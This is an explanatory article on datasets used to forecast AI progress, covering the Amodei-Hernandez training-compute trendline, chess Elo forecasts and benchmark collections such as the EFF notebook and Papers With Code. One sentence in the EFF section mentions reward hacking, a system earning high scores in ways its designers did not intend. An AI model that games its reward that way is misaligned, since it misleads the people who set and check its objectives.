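# Datasets that track progress in AI research, compared with the Amodei-Hernandez compute trendline

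## What counts as an indicator of progress in AI?

An indicator of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a quantity with a recorded history that a forecaster can extrapolate to predict future progress. Researchers have compiled many, including the scores of AI systems on standard tests, the number of papers the field publishes and the amount of computation used to build a system. The best-known indicator dates from 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, an AI developer, plotted the computation used to train well-known systems and found that it doubled every 3.4 months. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2019) named several rival efforts and judged that this plot "may be" the best technology indicator. Assessing that judgement requires knowing what forecasters use indicators for and what makes an indicator good.

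Trend extrapolation is probably the most common statistical method for forecasting a technology, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020). The forecaster plots past values against time, fits a line or a curve, and reads off the value at a later date. This requires a single quantity measured in the same way at many dates, and no such series exists for much of what people want to know about AI, such as yearly levels of "machine intelligence" since 1960. Without such data, forecasters rely on judgement, which has a poor record. In a talk in the late 1950s, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, quotes his prediction in a review of early forecasts.

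The standard example of a successful indicator is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked several properties of computer chips at once, including the cost per transistor, the number of pins and the speed of the logic. After some years, the number of transistors per chip turned out to follow a smooth curve. The Semiconductor Industry Association later wrote that curve into its formal roadmap, which made it partly a target, so its continued regularity is due in part to the industry's planning.

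Researchers disagree about how far to trust extrapolation. Gruetzemacher cites retrospective studies in which statistical forecasts of technology were more accurate than forecasts from other methods, and in which computers and autonomous systems were the most predictable subjects. He also cites Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, who warned in 2017 that "simply extrapolating past trends will be misleading". He considers the assumption behind extrapolation naïve but often correct.

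### Inputs, activity and outputs

Some series track inputs to AI development, such as computation, money and researchers' labour. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input. Other series track activity, meaning the visible work of the research community, such as the number of AI papers published in a year. A third group tracks outputs, meaning what the finished systems can do, such as how well the best chess program plays.

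A data series that measures AI outputs is hard to construct, though it would seem the natural choice for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do in five years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the applications of AI are varied and keep changing, that the methods psychologists use to test people do not carry over to machines, and that most forecasts therefore concern some subfield and not the broad objective of AI research. A series for one subfield, such as image recognition, gives little guidance on another, such as translation.

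Inputs are easier to count, and their units keep their meaning. An arithmetic operation in 2012 is the same as one in 2018. But an input series measures effort, and forecasting results from it requires a measured relation between the two. Computer chess had such a relation. Researchers knew from the late 1970s that chess machines grew stronger as their hardware grew faster, and by 1985 an extrapolation of the experimental data indicated that a thousandfold increase in speed might be enough for a machine of world-champion class. The project that started that year to test the idea eventually became IBM's Deep Blue. The people who first plotted training compute had no comparably precise relation for AI in general.

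A few series fit more than one of these categories. Algorithmic efficiency, for example, relates an output to an input because it measures how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that, apart from surveys, the most significant AI forecasts may be extrapolations of algorithmic efficiency and two inputs: the compute behind groundbreaking models and investment in large AI projects.

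Gruetzemacher distinguishes technology indicators, which relate directly to the progress of the technology in question, from social indicators, which describe the society around it through economic, demographic or educational data. By these definitions, test scores and training compute are technology indicators, while the number of computer-science graduates would be a social indicator. His 2019 judgement concerned only technology indicators.

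### Units and rates of growth

To train a model, developers run a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, so that the model's outputs fit a body of data. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is, for example, one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Writers sometimes confuse FLOP, an amount of arithmetic, with FLOP per second, the rate used to measure hardware speed.

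Amodei and Hernandez measured training compute in petaflop/s-days because the totals are so large. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. A processor running at a tenth of that speed would need ten days to perform the same number of operations.

Measures of output usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might consist of photographs, each with a correct label, and a system's score would be the share it labels correctly.

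For quantities that grow by a roughly constant factor each year, the usual summary is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If that time is d months, then after t months the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), and setting t to 12 gives the growth per year:

yearly growth factor = 2^(12/d)

A quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, each year. One that doubles every 24 months grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.4, so the gap between them becomes very large over several years.

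| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 205,000x |
| 6 months | 4x | about 1,000x |
| 12 months | 2x | 32x |
| 24 months | 1.4x | 5.7x |

Forecasts based on short doubling times are also sensitive to small errors. A doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 3.4 lowers the five-year growth factor from about 205,000 to about 145,000. A long-range forecast therefore depends heavily on the exact slope of the fitted line, and on which systems were used to fit it.

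### Three requirements, and the case of chess

From the literature on technology forecasting Gruetzemacher takes three requirements that a technology indicator should ideally meet:

1. It measures the level of the technology's functionality, that is, how well the technology does its job.
2. It applies both to the new technology and to any older technologies that the new one replaces.
3. Enough data exist to compute its historical values.

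Chess ratings come unusually close to meeting all of these criteria. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. If player A is rated D points above player B, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a win as one point and a draw as half. The expected score is 0.5 for equally rated players, about 0.64 for a player with a 100-point lead, and about 0.91 for one with a 400-point lead.

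The rating measures functionality almost by definition, since a program is supposed to win games and its rating rises only when it does better than expected. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against one another on standard hardware over thousands of games. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by AI Impacts, a nonprofit that researches AI forecasting, treats the rise of the top SSDF rating from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line and finds one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of ordinary progress. At that point SSDF moved some programs to a faster computer with more memory, just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained about 120 points. The rating therefore belongs to a program together with the machine it runs on, and a forecaster needs further data to know how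 much of the progress is due to better software.

Elo ratings also apply to human chess players, whom programs have overtaken. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts the human range at roughly 800, for a beginner, to 2882, the highest rating on record when the page was written. Games between programs show only how programs compare with one another, so putting programs and people on the same scale requires games between the two.

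The SSDF list documents ratings from 1984 onward. According to the blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top entry that year was a program rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor. Earlier ratings are less reliable. *ROBOT*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), charts ratings from about 800 in the second half of the 1950s to over 2700 in 1997, but AI Impacts could find no transparent sources for the low early ratings.

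Taken at face value, Moravec's endpoints imply a gain of a little under 50 Elo points a year. Ratings that rise by a steady amount have no fixed doubling time, but they can be converted to odds of winning, which do. Under the Elo formula, a gain of 120 points doubles a player's odds against a fixed opponent, so on Moravec's figures the best machine's odds doubled about every two and a half years. Whether a series looks linear or exponential can thus depend on the scale used to record it.

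The best-known forecast from chess ratings appeared in 1995, in the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig plotted the Elo rating of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the trend, and predicted that a program would surpass world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match.

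Russell and Norvig's forecast was impressive, but they looked only two years ahead with thirty years of data, which is about as favourable as conditions for forecasting get. Winning a match also does not establish a higher rating. Under the Elo formula, a score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points, and if Deep Blue had lost one of the games it won, Kasparov would have won the match by the same margin. Going by ratings, AI Impacts puts the year the top machine passed the top human at 2006. *A closer look at chess scalings* gives 2005, for the program Shredder 9 on an ordinary desktop processor, whereas Deep Blue ran on purpose-built IBM hardware. The forecast was right about the match but, on these ratings, eight or nine years early.

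Other people had made predictions too, and it is easy to pick out a single success afterwards. David Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions about computer chess to see how close each had come. He then compared these educated guesses with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions a machine examines per second and one from the yearly improvement in playing strength. The number of positions examined is close to an input, and playing strength is an output.

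Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat Russell and Norvig's chess forecast as an exception among attempts to forecast AI, most of which have gone poorly. They suggest this is because most forecasters tried to predict something much vaguer than performance on a widely accepted measure. Chess ratings also meet the requirement that an indicator apply to the older technology, in this case human players. This made the forecast meaningful, because Kasparov's rating marked the level a program would need to reach to rival him. Many AI data series have no such reference point. The online article *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text. One can extend a straight line through past perplexity values, but nobody can tell in advance what level of perplexity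 corresponds to what quality of chess.

AI as a whole has no Elo rating. Where no indicator meets every requirement, Gruetzemacher advises forecasters to look for those that come closest. The question is then which of the series that researchers have compiled on AI best satisfies the three requirements. Answering it involves trade-offs, since a series with a long and consistent history may measure functionality only indirectly, while a direct measure may cover one narrow task for a few years.

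## How was the Amodei-Hernandez trendline made?

Amodei and Hernandez published their plot on 16 May 2018 in OpenAI's web post *AI and compute*. In their view, progress in AI comes from better algorithms, more data, and more compute for training. They wrote that algorithms and data are hard to track but compute is "unusually quantifiable", so it offered a way to measure at least one input.

Amodei and Hernandez counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because they thought it was the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. A company with a huge data centre could not necessarily use all of it on one model, since there were limits on how many chips could usefully share a training run.

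### The fifteen systems

Amodei and Hernandez included a system only if it was relatively well known, used a lot of compute for its time, and had enough published information to estimate that compute. They gave no numerical threshold for any of these conditions, so another researcher applying them could have chosen somewhat different systems.

The chart shows 15 systems from 2012 to the end of 2017. All are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of parameters arranged in connected layers. The key early system is AlexNet, which won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin in September 2012. The latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which the laboratory DeepMind used to master the board game Go and then other games. The systems in between are several more image classifiers, a speech recogniser, two translation systems, a player of Atari video games, a program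 that designs neural networks, and OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Few of the papers stated how much compute the researchers had used, so Amodei and Hernandez had to estimate it. Where a paper described the network fully enough, they counted the operations. During training, each example goes forward through the network to produce an output, and the program then works backward through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters. The two passes together take about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone. Most of this arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. The estimate is therefore:

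training compute = (multiply-adds per forward pass) × 2 × 3 × (number of examples) × (passes through the data)

For AlexNet, the forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, and the researchers trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the whole set 90 times:

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10^17, presumably from less heavily rounded inputs. This is 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

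The other method starts from the hardware. Most of the systems ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that manufacturers first developed for video games. If a paper reported how many GPUs the researchers used and for how long, the estimate is:

training compute = (number of chips) × (peak speed of each chip) × (training time) × (utilization)

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for ordinary processors, based on OpenAI's own experience, unless they had more specific information. AlexNet's developers reported training for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflops:

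2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

The published figure is 0.0058, about 7% above the result from counting operations. If the operation count is right, AlexNet's two GPUs ran at about 31% of their peak speed, close to the assumed utilization of 33%.

Amodei and Hernandez could count operations for most of the papers and relied on GPU time for "a significant minority". They used both methods whenever they could, and in most cases they also confirmed the result with the paper's authors. They aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3. They counted every operation the same, whatever its numerical precision, and did not count ensembles, in which several models vote on an answer.

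The appendix to the post contains calculations for 11 of the 15 systems. The results, in petaflop/s-days, are as follows.

| System | Task | From counting operations | From GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Dropout | image recognition | – | 0.0021 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | image recognition | – | 0.0062 |
| DQN | Atari video games | 0.000027 | – |
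| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| ResNet | image recognition | 0.117 | – |
| DeepSpeech2 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Xception | image recognition | – | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | designing networks | 22 | 31 |
| Neural Machine Translation | translation | – | 79 |

For the five systems with two estimates, the methods agree within a factor of about 1.4. Some of the printed results differ slightly from what their inputs give. The inputs for Seq2Seq multiply to about 0.13, but the printed result is 0.085, and the GPU-time inputs for VGG multiply to 0.10, but the printed result is 0.12. Both differences are well within the stated margin.

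Errors of this size have little effect on the trend because it covers such a large range. If the estimate for the largest system were wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the error would be about 1.6 doublings out of 18. That would change a doubling time of 3.4 months, measured from the first system to the last, to between 3.1 and 3.7 months. An error in the assumed utilization matters even less if it affects all the systems equally, since it would raise or lower the whole line without changing its slope.

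Two of the higher points may not measure the same thing as the lower ones. In Neural Architecture Search, a program proposes designs for networks, and the researchers train each design to see how well it works. Its 22 petaflop/s-days is the total for 12,800 networks, each of which took less compute than AlexNet. The calculations for the other systems cover a single training run and leave out the trial runs in which researchers tested designs by hand.

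For Neural Machine Translation, Google's translation system, the hardware in the published paper implies about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez wanted a figure for the version that Google put into service, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times. This suggests 10 to 100 times as much compute. They multiplied by the geometric mean, √(10 × 100) ≈ 32, and got 79 petaflop/s-days. The full range of 10 to 100 gives 24 to 240 petaflop/s-days, so uncertainty about the multiplier alone is as large as the whole stated margin of error, without counting any uncertainty about the hardware.

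### The headline figure and its corrections

The post's headline claim is that training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. The appendix has no calculation for four of the systems, including AlphaGo Zero, but *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for AI Impacts, estimates AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing that figure by each of the two estimates for AlexNet gives a factor of about 320,000 or 340,000, consistent with the headline claim.

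The 3.4-month doubling time is consistent with the 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. An increase of that size is about 18.2 doublings, which take about 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and the AlphaGo Zero paper from October 2017, 61 months later.

People who repeated the finding often overstated the period it covered. According to IPWatchdog (2018), a news site on patents and technology policy, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a US House committee in June 2018 that compute had doubled every 3.5 months over six years, a 300,000-fold increase. Six full years at that rate would give an increase of about 1.6 million-fold. The 300,000-fold figure matches the doubling rate only if the period ends with AlphaGo Zero, about seven months before the post appeared.

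The original post gave the same 3.5-month doubling time as Brockman. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day after the post, preserves the original wording, which compared 3.5 months with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law. At that rate, Moore's law would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period. OpenAI later corrected the 3.5 months to 3.4, and the Moore's law figures to a two-year doubling time and a 7-fold increase.

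The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months looks like rounding, since the data did not change. The original caption, which AI Impacts also reproduced, gave the fitted line's doubling time as 3.43 months.

The correction to Moore's law has a larger effect on how unusual the trend appears. The doubling time for AI training was about a fifth of the Moore's law doubling time with the original figures, and about a seventh with the corrected ones. Hao (2019) used the same ratio in the headline of an MIT Technology Review article, *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*.

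OpenAI attributes the growth in compute partly to faster, more specialised chips, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The inputs in the appendix support this. AlexNet was trained on 2 GPUs for five and a half days, while Neural Architecture Search used 800 GPUs for 28 days. Between the two, the number of chips rose 400-fold, the training time about 5-fold, and the speed of each chip less than 3-fold.

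The post describes this growth in stages. From 2012 to 2014, most researchers used between one and eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, new techniques relaxed that limit, at least for some applications. For instance, researchers learned to process much larger batches of examples at once, and Google built its own AI chips, called TPUs, with faster connections between them.

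### What the selection rule leaves out

In June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design used in most large language models since. Amodei and Hernandez estimated its training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. They left it off the chart and put it in a separate list of "recent novel results that used modest amounts of compute". The trendline does include Neural Machine Translation, an earlier Google translation system that used nearly 900 times as much compute.

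The Transformer doesn't meet the condition that a system must have used a lot of compute *for its time*. Seq2Seq, also a translation system, used 0.085 petaflop/s-days, almost the same amount as the Transformer, but it is on the chart because it dates from 2014. By mid-2017, a line that starts at AlexNet and doubles every 3.4 months reaches about 600 petaflop/s-days, almost 7,000 times what the Transformer used.

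The list of modest results contains five other items, which OpenAI dates to 2013 and 2014:

- *Learning to Align and Translate*, a translation method that let a network concentrate on the relevant words of a sentence, at 0.018 petaflop/s-days
- generative adversarial networks, a way of producing realistic images, at less than 0.006
- the Adam optimizer, a widely used procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, at less than 0.0007
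- Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers, at less than 0.00045
- variational autoencoders, another way of generating data, at less than 0.0000055

These estimates are rougher than those on the chart, because Amodei and Hernandez used only one method for each and made conservative guesses about missing details. They said the list was not material to their quantitative analysis. It did not affect the line they fitted, but only because their rule had already excluded such systems.

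The choice of systems affects the slope far more than estimation errors do. Xception, Neural Architecture Search and Neural Machine Translation all appeared in the autumn of 2016, but a line from AlexNet to Xception doubles about every 4.9 months, compared with 4.1 months for Neural Architecture Search and 3.5 for Neural Machine Translation. A line from AlexNet to the Transformer doubles only every 14 months. A fit to 15 points is steadier than a line through two of them, but it still depends on which systems the authors included.

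Amodei and Hernandez did not apply the rule strictly, either. Their chart includes DQN, the Atari player from late 2013, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 200 times less than AlexNet used the year before. *Learning to Align and Translate* used several hundred times as much compute as DQN but was put on the modest list. They may have included DQN because it was well known. If they used it in the fit, it made the line a little steeper, because it is a low point near the start.

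The selection rule still makes sense for tracking how large the largest training runs are becoming. It leaves out the small ones, just as the chess forecasters followed the best program and ignored the average one. The slope also does not seem to be peculiar to these 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of 3.7 months using 31 systems from the same years. But because of the rule, the line describes how much compute went into prominent, expensive projects, not how much an important advance requires. These amounts can differ greatly. The Transformer was an important advance, but OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* later reported that one surpassed Seq2Seq at translating English into French with 61 times less training compute.

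The requirement of published information probably has the opposite effect, since the true maximum in a given year could lie above the line. Amodei and Hernandez noted that companies might already be running training jobs on the scale of AlphaGo Zero for commercial products. The chart would omit any such job if the company didn't publish its details.

### The 2019 addendum

The original chart began in 2012, so it could not show whether the rapid growth was new. In November 2019 OpenAI published an addendum, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, that extended the series back to 1959. The addendum added ten papers, by Sevilla and colleagues' count. The oldest system is the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections. Later systems include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits.

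Sastry and colleagues used the earlier methodology. Where possible, they wrote new implementations of the old models and had a program count the operations. They aimed only for the right order of magnitude on the points before 2012, because many of the old papers gave few details about the hardware and computers varied more than they do now.

They found that compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in step with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months from about 2012. At these rates, compute doubled about 26 times in the first 53 years and 18 times in the next five.

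This contrast holds despite the larger errors. A tenfold error in the first or last point of the older series would change its doubling time from 24 months to between 21 and 27, which is still many times longer than 3.4 months. The exact year of the change is harder to establish from so few systems. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez described "a clear kink" in the graph and credited it to AlexNet, which had convinced people that neural networks could be economically useful. He said compute could then grow faster than the number of researchers because training a researcher takes years, whereas many chips already existed and were being used for other work.

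OpenAI also concluded from the older data that the compute behind learning systems seems to have grown at much the same pace through all the booms and "winters" (periods when funding dried up) that historians usually describe in AI. The evidence for this is weaker than for the two eras. The series covers only systems that learn from data, so it would not show a boom and bust in expert systems, which apply rules that people write by hand. A footnote to the addendum acknowledges that much of the investment before 2012 went into expert systems.

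### What the authors claimed, and what they did not

Amodei and Hernandez called compute one input to progress. They wrote that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many fields of AI, but that heavy use of compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. Their post does not measure performance, so it cannot show how much a system improves when its compute doubles.

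Hernandez told 80,000 Hours that the work "didn't make it clear" whether compute was more important than algorithms or data. He thought it showed that compute deserved attention and that researchers could measure it well, so the remaining uncertainty lay in algorithms and data. He said the work modestly shifted his own expectations towards faster progress, and he thought that people with different starting assumptions could reasonably interpret the same chart differently.

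OpenAI is cautious about predicting the trend's future but gives several reasons why it could continue. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and researchers could combine the new ways of spreading training over many chips. The largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. Companies also used most of their neural network compute to run finished models, and could divert some of it to training. But cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency.

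From this the authors concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This is a weaker claim than a forecast that the trend would continue. They added that past trends are not enough to predict how long this one would last or what would happen in the meantime. They recommended starting to address safety and malicious uses of AI without waiting for certainty. The 2019 addendum repeats that the authors were "very uncertain" about future compute, and it suggests that governments consider more funding for academic researchers, who were finding some kinds of AI research too expensive.

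Brockman went further at the House hearing in 2018. Carey quotes him as saying "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", using hardware technologies that already existed. Five more years of doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied the compute of the largest training run by about another 200,000. Carey called the prediction bold because he estimated that private companies would run out of money to sustain the trend within those five years.

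## What did the collections of benchmark results record, and why did they go out of date?

Amodei and Hernandez recorded how much arithmetic went into AI systems, but not how well the systems performed. Other researchers were already gathering published benchmark scores and plotting them against time. Gruetzemacher wanted a technology indicator to measure how well the technology does its job, and these collections come closer to that than compute does. Few of them stayed current for long. Some lost their maintainers, and many of the benchmarks became so easy that they no longer distinguished the best systems from one another.

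### The EFF notebook

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online, launched the broadest of the early collections in 2017. It said at the time that there was no good single place to look up the best results on well-defined machine learning tests. EFF was mainly interested in policy. It wanted to know which types of AI it would soon have to deal with in law and politics, and it hoped the data would help journalists and policymakers anticipate risks such as threats to privacy.

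*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) collected benchmark results in a notebook, a web document that combines text, program code and charts. The notebook was organised around problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is the ability to learn an important category of task, such as classifying images. A metric, usually a benchmark, is one way of measuring progress on a problem. A measurement is one algorithm's score on a metric at a particular time. For example, AlexNet's error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a measurement from October 2012.

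Eckersley and Nasser also tagged some problems by their relation to human ability. The tag "agi", for artificial general intelligence, marks problems that most capable humans can solve. "Super" marks problems that only the best humans or human organisations can solve, and "verysuper" marks problems that not even they can solve. Eckersley and Nasser called human performance "a very arbitrary standard", though a familiar one. They did not apply "agi" to the problem of avoiding reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They wrote that humans themselves are only partly resistant to reward hacking, and that addiction seems to be one example.

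By the time a copy of the notebook was saved in 2017, Eckersley and Nasser had entered 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements. They had tagged 27 of the problems "agi", two "super" and none "verysuper". The subjects the metrics covered included image recognition, chess and Go, Atari video games, speech recognition, translation, reading comprehension and writing computer programs.

The compilers marked 61 of the 129 metrics, or 47%, as solved. That percentage depends heavily on how finely they divided each field, so it doesn't measure the share of AI that researchers had solved. Each Atari game counts as a separate metric, and these games make up 58 of the 129 metrics and 46 of the 61 solved ones. Outside Atari, 15 of 71 metrics, or 21%, were marked as solved. One game appears twice, as "Pit Fall" and as "Pitfall!".

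Coverage was thinnest for the abilities that people associate with general intelligence. Of the 57 problems, 34 had no metric, including learning from a single example and learning several tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. The problem of building one system that handles a wide range of tasks did have a metric, "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system", but no system had a score on it.

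Eckersley and Nasser entered much of the data by hand and collected some of the rest with scrapers, programs that extract data from web pages and documents. One scraper read results from Rodrigo Benenson's computer vision website but skipped dozens from the Pascal VOC contests, in which systems locate objects in pictures. Another parsed tables of Atari scores that the two had copied from research papers. The notebook names five benchmarks for detecting pedestrians but gives no results for them. Performance on these benchmarks is a trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms, and Eckersley and Nasser had not decided how to put it on one scale.

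Dates were another source of error. Researchers often revise a paper after posting it, and the later version may contain better scores. Eckersley and Nasser's rule was to use the date of the version that first reported a result, but they admitted they had not checked this carefully for roughly the first 100 measurements. An error of several months hardly matters in a table of the best results, but it matters more to a forecaster fitting a rate of improvement to a few years of data.

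The notebook could not show how performance depended on compute, either. The InfoQ news item *Electronic Frontier Foundation Measuring Progress of Artificial Intelligence* (July 2017) reported that EFF was encouraging contributors to add the speed and efficiency of training methods. But Eckersley and Nasser said in the project's description that they did not track these, although they would have liked to. They also said the project was not meant to answer when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

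They hoped that the notebook would become a self-sustaining community effort, and anyone could propose additions through the code-sharing site GitHub. But the work was laborious. They explained why some datasets were missing by writing, "There are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!" Their list of unsolved AI problems included finding new machine learning results in research papers automatically. According to a banner on the archived page, the project was active during 2017 and nobody has updated it since.

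### Shared data and Constantin's plots

Eckersley and Nasser merged Benenson's results with the Swedish chess ratings, Gabriel Synnaeve's collection of speech recognition scores and Katja Grace's data on progress in algorithms. They also used a data file by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, which Eckersley and Nasser describe as a "collection of AI progress measurements". Another source was *Performance Trends in AI*, a set of plots by the mathematician Sarah Constantin.

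Agreement among these projects is weak evidence because they copied from one another, so the same trend in several collections might come from one set of measurements. For instance, Constantin's chess plot and the notebook's chess data both draw on the Swedish list, and Constantin reproduced Brundage's plot of Atari scores.

The notebook included little interpretation of the curves, but Constantin examined whether deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had sped up progress. In chess, she found the same straight line and 2008 jump as AI Impacts, and deep learning had played no part in the jump. In speech recognition, she found a sudden improvement around 2011, when deep networks arrived.

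The evidence for language was weaker. Scores for answering questions and recognising paraphrases had risen fairly steadily, but she saw no sign that deep learning had pushed them above the earlier trend. She found no clear trend for translation. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how much of the machine's wording overlaps with a human translation. Google's new neural system of 2016 did not stand out much on BLEU, yet human raters judged it far better than the old system. BLEU scores may therefore have understated progress in translation.

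She first plotted accuracy on ImageNet and concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing. After publication, readers objected that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink near that limit even if systems keep improving quickly. She then plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate, and ImageNet performance rose roughly in a straight line, with a jump in 2012. Five of six other image benchmarks also showed a clear upward trend. The possible exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which error rates were already very low.

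The ImageNet results in Eckersley and Nasser's notebook show how this works. The table below gives the best result from each yearly contest. The last column expresses the logarithm as the number of times the error rate has halved since 2010:

halvings = log₂(error in 2010 / error in the given year)

| Year | Error | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy over previous year | Halvings of error since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
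| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | – | 0 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 2.4 points | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 9.3 points | 0.78 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 88.3% | 4.7 points | 1.26 |
| 2014 | 7.4% | 92.6% | 4.3 points | 1.93 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 3.8 points | 2.98 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.6 points | 3.24 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.7 points | 3.65 |

The same eight numbers show progress either slowing sharply or speeding up a little, depending on the measure. Accuracy rose 16.4 points from 2010 to 2013 but only 5.2 points from 2014 to 2017, while the error rate halved 1.26 times in the earlier period and 1.72 times in the later one.

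The choice of scale also affects forecasts. A forecaster in August 2014 who drew a straight line through the accuracies of 2010 and 2014 would have predicted an accuracy of about 108% for July 2017, which is impossible. A straight line through the error rates on a logarithmic scale would have predicted an error rate of 2.8%, fairly close to the actual 2.3%. That is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic scale here, but it does not make the scale right in general. Benchmarks usually contain some wrong labels, and a system that correctly identifies a mislabelled picture is marked wrong. Once the error rate approaches the share of wrong labels, the logarithmic curve must flatten too.

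### Papers With Code

Papers With Code, a website launched in 2018, offered a way to keep collections of benchmark results up to date. It linked machine learning papers to their code and to tables of benchmark results. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), authors could submit their own results, other people could submit results for them, and a tool automatically extracted tables from papers. Automatic extraction was close to the task that Eckersley and Nasser had listed as an unsolved problem in 2017.

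The site grew far beyond what a few volunteers could have collected by hand. Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, counted more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards (tables that rank systems by their scores on one benchmark) and over 1,000 tasks, according to the online course provider Coursera. His count probably dates from the site's early years, because researchers who used its data in 2022 found results for 3,765 benchmarks in just two fields.

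Papers With Code joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, with an assurance that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource". Despite its size, it shut down in July 2025. López-Moreno and colleagues blame the shutdown on its dependence on a single company, and argue that even widely used research infrastructure can disappear when maintaining it no longer fits the host's priorities.

Accounts differ on how much data was lost. Coursera says the site's data remain publicly available. López-Moreno and colleagues say that some of the information is not fully recoverable, including historical benchmark tables and the links from papers to code that other people had written for them. Both claims can be true if the surviving archives contain only part of what the live site displayed. An archive stops at the date of its last copy, so researchers can use it to study the years before 2025 but not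 to follow progress since.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it would continue the work, but its platform records less. Papers With Code accepted results from any source, whereas Hugging Face requires a model to be publicly available on its site and compatible with the evaluation software it supports. This excludes many of the strongest models, because their developers do not release them for download. A record of the best scores there would therefore lag behind the best systems, by an amount that could change over time.

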